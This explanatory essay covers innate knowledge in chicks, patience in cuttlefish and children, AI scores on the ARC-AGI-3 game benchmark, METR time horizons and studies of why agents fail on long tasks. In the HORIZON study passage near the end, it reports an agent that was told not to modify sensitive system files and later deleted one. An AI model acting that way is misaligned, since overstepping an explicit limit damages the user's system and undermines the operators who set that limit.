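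Another of the laboratory's experiments supports the case for innate knowledge. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised in a virtual world where an object that went out of sight always reappeared somewhere else. After thousands of these events, the chicks still behaved as though a hidden object stays where it is. A learner with only broad biases should have come to expect the object elsewhere. Chicks therefore seem to learn what a particular object looks like but to hatch with some expectations about how objects behave.

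A network can acquire similar expectations by watching video. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, the predecessor of LeCun's V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. The researchers used a method from infant research and showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Its prediction error was usually larger for the impossible clip. Even versions trained on about a week of unique footage did better than chance. The designers did not build in a concept of an object, but they did have the network predict an abstract summary of the video. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance.

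This shows that a system can learn some of the concepts Marcus calls innate, but not that babies learn them in the same way. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that training the same kind of network on recordings from cameras worn by young children did not significantly improve its performance on a harder physics test. The leading models were trained on vastly more video. Children also touch, drop and throw things, so they can test their expectations in a way that a network trained on recordings cannot.

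### Evolution as a training run

A defender of learning from scratch can reply that innate knowledge was learned too, by evolution. Zador himself described two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts what the next generation starts with, and the number of offspring serves as the reward. A network that starts from random weights has to do the learning of both loops. If so, comparing DQN's 39 days with a person's two hours leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind the person.

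The reply is a good answer to the claim that machines must be bad learners because babies learn so quickly. It is less reassuring about how much computation machines would need. Zador estimated that evolution drew on the lives of many quadrillions of animals, and no company can simulate that many.

However, a machine may not need to repeat all of evolution. Natural selection is slow because a whole life provides little more feedback than a count of offspring, while training can adjust a network after every prediction. Everything evolution passes on must also fit in the genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) suggests that this limit is useful because it pushes evolution towards simple circuit patterns that an animal can reuse when its surroundings change. Machines may therefore lack only a fairly small amount of well-chosen structure, although finding it could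 still take a long time.

Zador expected AI to progress in the same order as evolution. He proposed that researchers aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away. At the time, he thought networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed four-year-olds in both, without first reaching anything like a mouse's intelligence. Learning from human text let them skip much of what evolution and childhood supply to people. Zador's doubts apply better to physical skills. Garrido and colleagues observed in 2025 that systems that often beat people at language, coding or mathematics still struggled with physical common sense.

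### Waiting for better food

Psychologists usually test patience by offering a small reward now or a better one later. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) showed that even an invertebrate can wait for the better reward. Each cuttlefish saw a piece of king prawn and a live grass shrimp, which it preferred. It could eat the prawn at once, but it got the shrimp only if it left the prawn alone and waited. The delay began at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10 seconds. All six animals waited for the shrimp, the least patient for up to 50 seconds and the most patient for up to 130. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* reports that some turned away from the prawn, as if to distract themselves.

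The same cuttlefish then learned that one of two markers, dark grey or white, meant food. Once the cuttlefish had learned this rule, the researchers reversed it. The cuttlefish that had waited longest also learned both rules fastest. *Waiting for a better possibility* describes how more patient chimpanzees also did better on a range of other tasks.

With only six animals, a correlation normally has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, and one unusual animal can change it a lot. The evidence that cuttlefish can wait is stronger than the evidence linking waiting to learning. It shows that patience does not require a large vertebrate brain. It also does not require a social life or tools, two of the usual explanations for why self-control evolves. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*, the researchers think the patience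 may be a by-product of camouflage. A cuttlefish is safe while it sits still and exposed when it hunts, so it benefits from waiting for something worth catching. If they are right, this patience evolved for one purpose, and we may learn little from it about intelligence in general.

The best-known test of this kind is the marshmallow test, in which an adult leaves a child alone with a treat and promises a second one if the child waits. A 1990 study found that children who waited longer did considerably better as adolescents. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) examined newer data, concentrating on children whose mothers had not completed college. The link between waiting time and achievement at age 15 was half as strong as in the original research, and it shrank by a further two thirds after adjustment for family background, early ability and home life. Most of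 what remained depended on whether a child could wait 20 seconds, which is closer to resisting an impulse than to planning ahead.

Michaelson and Munakata (2020), in *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, analysed the same data differently and found that children who waited the full seven minutes had fewer behaviour problems at 15, even after allowing for their behaviour at age four. But waiting alone explained only about 3% of the differences in problem behaviour. Adding measures of self-control raised this to 17%, and adding measures of social support instead raised it to 30%. The test may therefore reflect a child's surroundings as much as the child. UCLA Anderson Review's *New study disavows marshmallow test's predictive powers* describes a follow-up of the original participants in their 40s, by a team that included Walter Mischel, who devised the test. Waiting time failed to predict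 about a dozen outcomes, including wealth, social standing and diet.

Children may also have good reasons not to wait. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* describes an experiment in which children waited an average of 734 seconds under normal conditions, but 535 and 394 seconds in two groups that had first experienced broken commitments. Doubt works like a discount factor. A 1% chance each second that the promise will fall through has the same effect as γ = 0.99, which has a half-life of 69 steps, so a child facing that risk who expects to wait more than 69 seconds for two marshmallows should eat the first one.

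Waiting time is thus a poor measure of intelligence even within one species, and comparisons between species are harder. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* describes several tests. In one, food piles up until the animal starts eating. In another, the animal must hold on to a snack and later exchange it for a better one. A two-minute wait may not mean the same thing in both tests. The largest comparison, of 567 animals from 36 species, found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of success, but *The comparative science of "self-control"* criticises its conclusions about self-control. One of the comparison's two tasks required no waiting, only the restraint to reach around a transparent cylinder instead of straight at the food inside.

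These tests suit machines even less well. An agent with a discount factor of 1 would wait for the second marshmallow however long it took, because its designer had chosen that number. It would have no hunger to resist, and no reason to doubt the promise unless its training had included broken promises. Its wait therefore can't be measured against the results for children and cuttlefish. The Sokoban agent that learned to pace before a risky push is a closer parallel, because nobody had set the length of that delay and it helped the agent solve the puzzle.

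## How frontier models handle unfamiliar games

A fairer way to compare people with machines is to give both a game that neither has seen before and count the moves each needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a set of 135 such games in March 2026. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, scored about 0.5% at best, but by November one of them had scored 100%.

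### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, contain static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's third benchmark, in which the solver has to take actions.

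The player sees a grid of 64×64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a square, or undo the last move. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI model gets the grid as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The designers left out letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and recognisable pictures such as keys. Dubey and colleagues had found that people rely heavily on clues like these. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game starts with an easy lesson, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

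Rewards are sparse because the only sign of success is reaching the next level. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it solves the easy first level of one game once in 355 attempts. Many Atari games give much stronger hints to a player who presses buttons at random, so success in these games is better evidence of planning than success in those Atari games.

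The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. The foundation then published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its own competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so a model can't do well on them just by memorising published solutions.

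### Scoring a level

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. For each level, h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and a is the number the AI took. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%. An AI that takes 8 has a ratio of 1.25, which the formula caps at 1.15 before squaring, for a score of about 132%. The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, which doesn't match the formula, but the difference matters little because a whole game can't score more than 100%.

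Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If an AI matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

Completing the first three levels perfectly would have earned 6/15, or 40%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them. A model therefore scores higher by working out the result of a move before making it than by trial and error. To save money, official tests also stop a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

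A score of 100% is a higher standard than "human baseline" suggests, because the baseline for a level excludes everyone who failed to complete it, and many players never finished a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores in 2026

The table shows how the leading scores rose during the year. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a means of acting. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

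| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The newest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's 4 December announcement, which Faisal (2026) covered in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Fable 5.2 leads when all models use the standard harness.

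In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called 7.8% a "scandalous" score for an otherwise very capable model. The record was almost four times that by the end of the month and eight times that in September, so the low score was a poor guide to what models would soon do.

Not every model shows this progress. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. These models are evidently much better at finding a rule from examples that someone else has chosen than at working out which experiments to try.

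### What a model forgets between moves

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game but could hardly play these small games. When they examined its attempts, they found two causes in the harness.

The first cause was that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Suppose the model works out that a blue block slides only when a red one touches the wall. Unless it writes this in its visible reply, it has to work out the rule again on its next turn from the record of its moves. The second cause was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost the record of its early moves.

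OpenAI changed both settings, so that the new harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game again before every move.

The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort on the 55 hidden games used for commercial models.

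| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning before each move helped a lot when the model had poor memory, probably because it had to keep re-deriving what it had already worked out, but made almost no difference when memory was good. Oddly, under the standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. A model that doesn't reason privately may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, where it can refer back to it. With reasoning off, there is also little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain there from the Provider Adapter presumably came from keeping the conversation.

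A model that plans well can still score badly if it loses its plan after every move. The scores from early 2026 therefore understated how well the models could plan, but nobody can say by how much because most of the models were never retested with better memory.

Better memory doesn't explain the whole rise, however. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones with similar settings. The best score within the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

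### Harnesses that supply a method

Other harnesses give the model a procedure as well as a memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, which has the model write a program that simulates the game. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes the program to predict how each action changes them, and tests it against everything that has happened so far. The model uses the program to plan, plays the plan in the real game, and revises the program when a prediction fails.

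With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. It had scored 13.3% on them with the official harness and 38.3% with better memory, so a method for building and using a world model added more than memory did. Part of the difference may come from reruns, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

People supplied the outline of Schema's planning procedure, much as they supplied AlphaZero's tree search. But AlphaZero's programmers also supplied the rules of the game, while Schema's model has to discover them and write its own simulator.

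*PRO-LONG* (2026) supplies less. It keeps a complete log of the game, which the model can search with code. In one case the model wrote a program that replayed every logged action to check whether its own model of the game predicted the boards it had seen. On the public games, PRO-LONG either beat the best earlier harnesses or came within two to four points of them, at about a fifth of the cost. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

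A harness can also include its designers' knowledge of the games. The foundation asked researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show that a public score can mean very little.

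According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this makes companies harder to compare, because each offers different settings, and asked only that they report settings and costs clearly. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

The distinction may matter less over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning had already done so, beginning as a way to prompt GPT-3 and later becoming part of OpenAI's o1. Astra's play suggests that Schema's method has started to move into models too.

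### What Astra wrote down

Under the standard harness, Astra built a model of the game in its notes without being told to. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it intended to do next. In a game with arms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's position, which way the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing.

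Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. It translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code, its planning was easier to see. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It added a second for combat when it learned how the guards behaved, and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game.

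Astra's maze programs meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, and the plan is visible without a probe. The notes from the standard harness are slightly weaker evidence, because a model might write down a plan but choose its moves in some other way. Researchers could test this by changing a note and checking whether the next moves change to match, as they did with the Sokoban agent's activations.

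Guez and colleagues' behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Astra handled new games after very little experience, and under the standard harness it generally did better with more time to think. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

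Astra beat the human baseline on how much experience it needed, which is the concern of Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it cost far more than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Systems with less help from human text

Every model in these results had learned from vast amounts of human writing before playing its first game. Systems that start with less can help show how much that training matters, although most of them have attempted only the static puzzles.

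| System | Before the test | Help supplied by people | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained on human text | Memory | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Frieder's agent | Open model trained on human text | Memory, coding tools, a procedure for testing ideas | – | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| 76-million-parameter network | Random weights | Solved example puzzles | – | 35.7% | – |
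| Vakde's transformer | Random weights | Solved example puzzles | 44% | 7% | – |
| AlexNot | No neural network | Basic concepts, program search | – | 13.3% | – |

The scores come from different sets of tasks within each benchmark, so only the large differences mean much.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for the foundation's competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. The agent uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit. In ARC-AGI-3, it tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The test games never change the model's weights, so everything the agent learns about them is in those files and in the conversation. It scored 75.56% with nine hours on a single graphics card. Faisal reports that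 the winner of this track, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. Playing these games fairly well thus no longer requires the largest and most expensive models, but it still seems to require a model that has learned from human text.

Small networks that start from random weights have to learn everything from the puzzles. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and from the solved examples inside the test puzzles, with the final answers hidden. On ARC-AGI-1, it matched the respectable score of the Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won the top award in the foundation's 2025 contest, according to ARC Prize. But Vakde's network solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about ten times as long as those in ARC-AGI-1.

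Small networks have improved since then. The 76-million-parameter model that Faisal mentions scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition had scored about 24% on the private tasks with a four-billion-parameter network. Machines that learn from scratch can therefore make some progress in abstract reasoning with very little data, but the small model's score is still far below the 91.25% that won this year's competition.

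AlexNot, a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle, on the principle that the shortest accurate description is probably the right one. It uses built-in concepts of objects and shapes to choose which programs to try first. When Case and Danger combined it with the 2025 winner, the combination scored 31.53%, more than either system alone, so the two methods solve partly different puzzles. This mildly supports Marcus's view that hybrids do better than neural networks alone. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic systems, and they offer only design sketches for ARC-AGI-3.

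ARC-AGI-3 is much harder for a learner without background knowledge, because it provides no solved examples. The learner has to create its own, and each attempt uses up actions. The closest thing to a test of learning from scratch was a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small convolutional network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this method as an informed search that relies on chance to find a winning combination. It explores better than random play but involves little planning.

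### Whether the models have learned to plan in new settings

The text that Astra learned from can't have contained the rules of the hidden games, but it did contain algebra, descriptions of experiments, advice on solving puzzles and many search programs. Astra therefore learned general methods from human writing for finding out how something works and then using that knowledge. The fact that people invented those methods doesn't show that Astra can't plan, since people also learn algebra and the habit of testing one idea at a time from others.

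The result challenges an argument the foundation made in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models reason well only in fields they know a lot about and where training can check their answers exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. The games were meant to expose that weakness, and for a few months they did. Several models can now work out games where specialized knowledge helps little.

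The argument could still hold if developers had trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The paper suggests that something like this may have happened with the earlier benchmarks. When Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC, it reasoned with the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Developers could also generate games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. This would be less effective because the hidden games differ from the public ones, but practice on thousands of varied games might still teach a model how such games tend to work. The model would then have learned to plan in games of this kind, and its success would be weaker evidence of ability at anything else.

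The games also limit what we can conclude. Each has fixed rules and a fixed goal, nothing in them is random, and a player can restart a level after a mistake. Most take a person a few minutes, and even a fairly long level may need only about 50 actions. They are a good test of exploring, building a world model and planning with it, but they hardly test patience, because no reward is more than a few minutes away and nothing else competes for the player's attention.

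Chollet was once among the best-known critics of language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an older remark in which he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The foundation's September report on Astra, which he reviewed before publication, has a very different tone. It calls Astra a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it adds that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 closed games cover only a small part of that range. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it has not changed its standard on this point.

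The ARC Prize Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The foundation's December announcement argued that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally. One of its examples was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which it attributed to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. That example makes the invention gap harder to define, because mathematicians had stated the problem exactly in the nineteenth century and still could not prove it, so the proof seems to have required more than applying known ideas. A test of invention will probably have to measure whether a machine can find a question worth answering, and there is no agreed way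 to score that.

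## How well AI agents stay on course over long tasks

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, which gives an agent little time to drift off course. Working on a software project or running a business takes days or months, and an agent that rarely goes wrong in a few minutes may be almost certain to go wrong over a week.

### How errors compound

If an agent does each step of a task correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, then it has a pⁿ chance of completing n steps correctly. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

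| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional 9 in an agent's success rate per step lets it handle tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in a ten-step test, but over 1,000 steps it raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than a third.

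This model is weak because it assumes that a single error ruins the whole task. A programmer who makes a mistake often sees a test fail and fixes it. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that checks its work can therefore complete longer tasks than one that makes fewer mistakes but doesn't check.

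Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. The models got less accurate as they went on, partly because having their own mistakes in the record made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

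### METR's time horizon

The steps of a real task are hard to define, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note on its method, METR gives the horizon for any success rate p as

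h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

Ord proposed an even simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that METR's early data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. A model's chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this rule, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%.

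The rule describes the average better than it describes individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, with an even chance of failing each attempt, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures must therefore come from something the model cannot do, which longer tasks are more likely to include.

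A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, though it is often misread as meaning that the agent can work alone for that long. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time. METR counts only tasks that are hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task.

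### From two hours to a working week

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that guess was much too low. The newest figure comes from a report in The Information, which Faisal relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The report also put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

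These horizons are uncertain because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that measurement is becoming more difficult in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

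Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. METR averages only successful human attempts, and counting the people who failed made the models' horizons 28–47% longer.

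However, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of a few years ago look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the rise since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past half an hour.

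A more serious limit is that METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update added open-ended work, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

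Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The ratios are rough because he estimated the METR horizons from general capability scores, but errors in those estimates alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

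None of this proves that agents stray from their goals. A model that designs a useless evaluation may have worked steadily on it throughout but misjudged what would be useful.

### Tests that vary only the length

An agent can fail a long task through poor planning (it chose a bad course), poor memory (it lost information it needed) or poor persistence (it had a good plan and the right information but stopped following the plan). Three studies from early 2026 tried to isolate what goes wrong as tasks get longer.

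*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models had to write out every move in advance. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all got steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and nearly always failed in the longest corridors.

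Monti and colleagues suspected the models were miscounting. A model that miscounts at 2.7% of squares would solve about half of the 25-move corridors but only 6% of the 100-move ones. The errors support this explanation, since the models usually moved in the right direction but stopped in the wrong place. A conventional planning program helped GPT-5-mini only modestly, because the model often gave it a faulty description of the corridor. In long corridors, models also tended to repeat the same move or thought until they reached their output limit.

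The corridor offers no choices, so the test measures counting and keeping track far more than planning. Monti and colleagues nevertheless suggested that the decline reflects a limit in the models' architecture. Such a limit is unlikely to matter much in practice, because a model that writes programs can use one to count squares without error. GPT-6 Astra later wrote its own route-finding programs for an ARC-AGI-3 maze.

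In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a test that lengthens ordinary tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight actions, even if an agent takes more. They lengthened some tasks by adding necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, and others by joining separate tasks.

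GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet handled small extensions to their tasks, but suddenly began to fail almost every time as the extensions grew. They began failing sooner on tasks involving websites and robots than on those involving databases and operating systems. Some of this decline results simply from joining separate tasks, which does not make one longer task by METR's definition. An agent that completes each of four tasks 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time, even if it never loses track of anything.

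To find out why agents failed, the researchers had a language model read over 3,100 runs and assign seven types of failure:

- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making a false assumption
- making a bad plan
- ignoring an instruction that was still in the conversation
- building on an earlier error
- losing information that no longer fitted in the conversation.

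The fifth type is the most interesting for persistence. In one case, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. The researchers called this "catastrophic forgetting", but not in the usual sense, since the agent had lost neither the information nor a skill.

Wang, Bai and colleagues concluded that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their totals support the claim about planning better than the claim about memory, since the two kinds of forgetting, together with false assumptions, made up only 27.5% of failures. The labels also overlap, because an agent may make a bad plan after ignoring an instruction. They are partly a matter of opinion too, as two human experts who labelled the same 40 runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

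A stronger method is to change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. They set up some links to look promising but lead nowhere useful. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, often followed these when it picked the best-looking link at each step. Keeping several candidate routes only delayed the problem. The model did much better when it looked a few links ahead before choosing, and it was also more likely to recover from a mistake.

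The researchers then forced every method's first choice. The methods all did about equally well when they had to start with the right link, and all failed when they had to start with the trap. This is good evidence that short-sighted early choices caused the failures in this test. Their remedy, FLARE, plans with a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, takes one step, and then plans again. It often let the small Llama model beat the much larger GPT-4o.

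They also proved that a policy guided by immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly, and that looking one step ahead can be enough to fix this, provided the important consequence is close enough for that one step to reveal. If the corridor robot judges a step only by its immediate points, it takes the small prize on its left. Looking one step further would not help, because the large prize is 21 squares away.

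The paper's title overstates its result, because the paper defines reasoning as choosing by immediate scores, which excludes foresight. A model that writes out what would follow from each option is both reasoning in the ordinary sense and planning.

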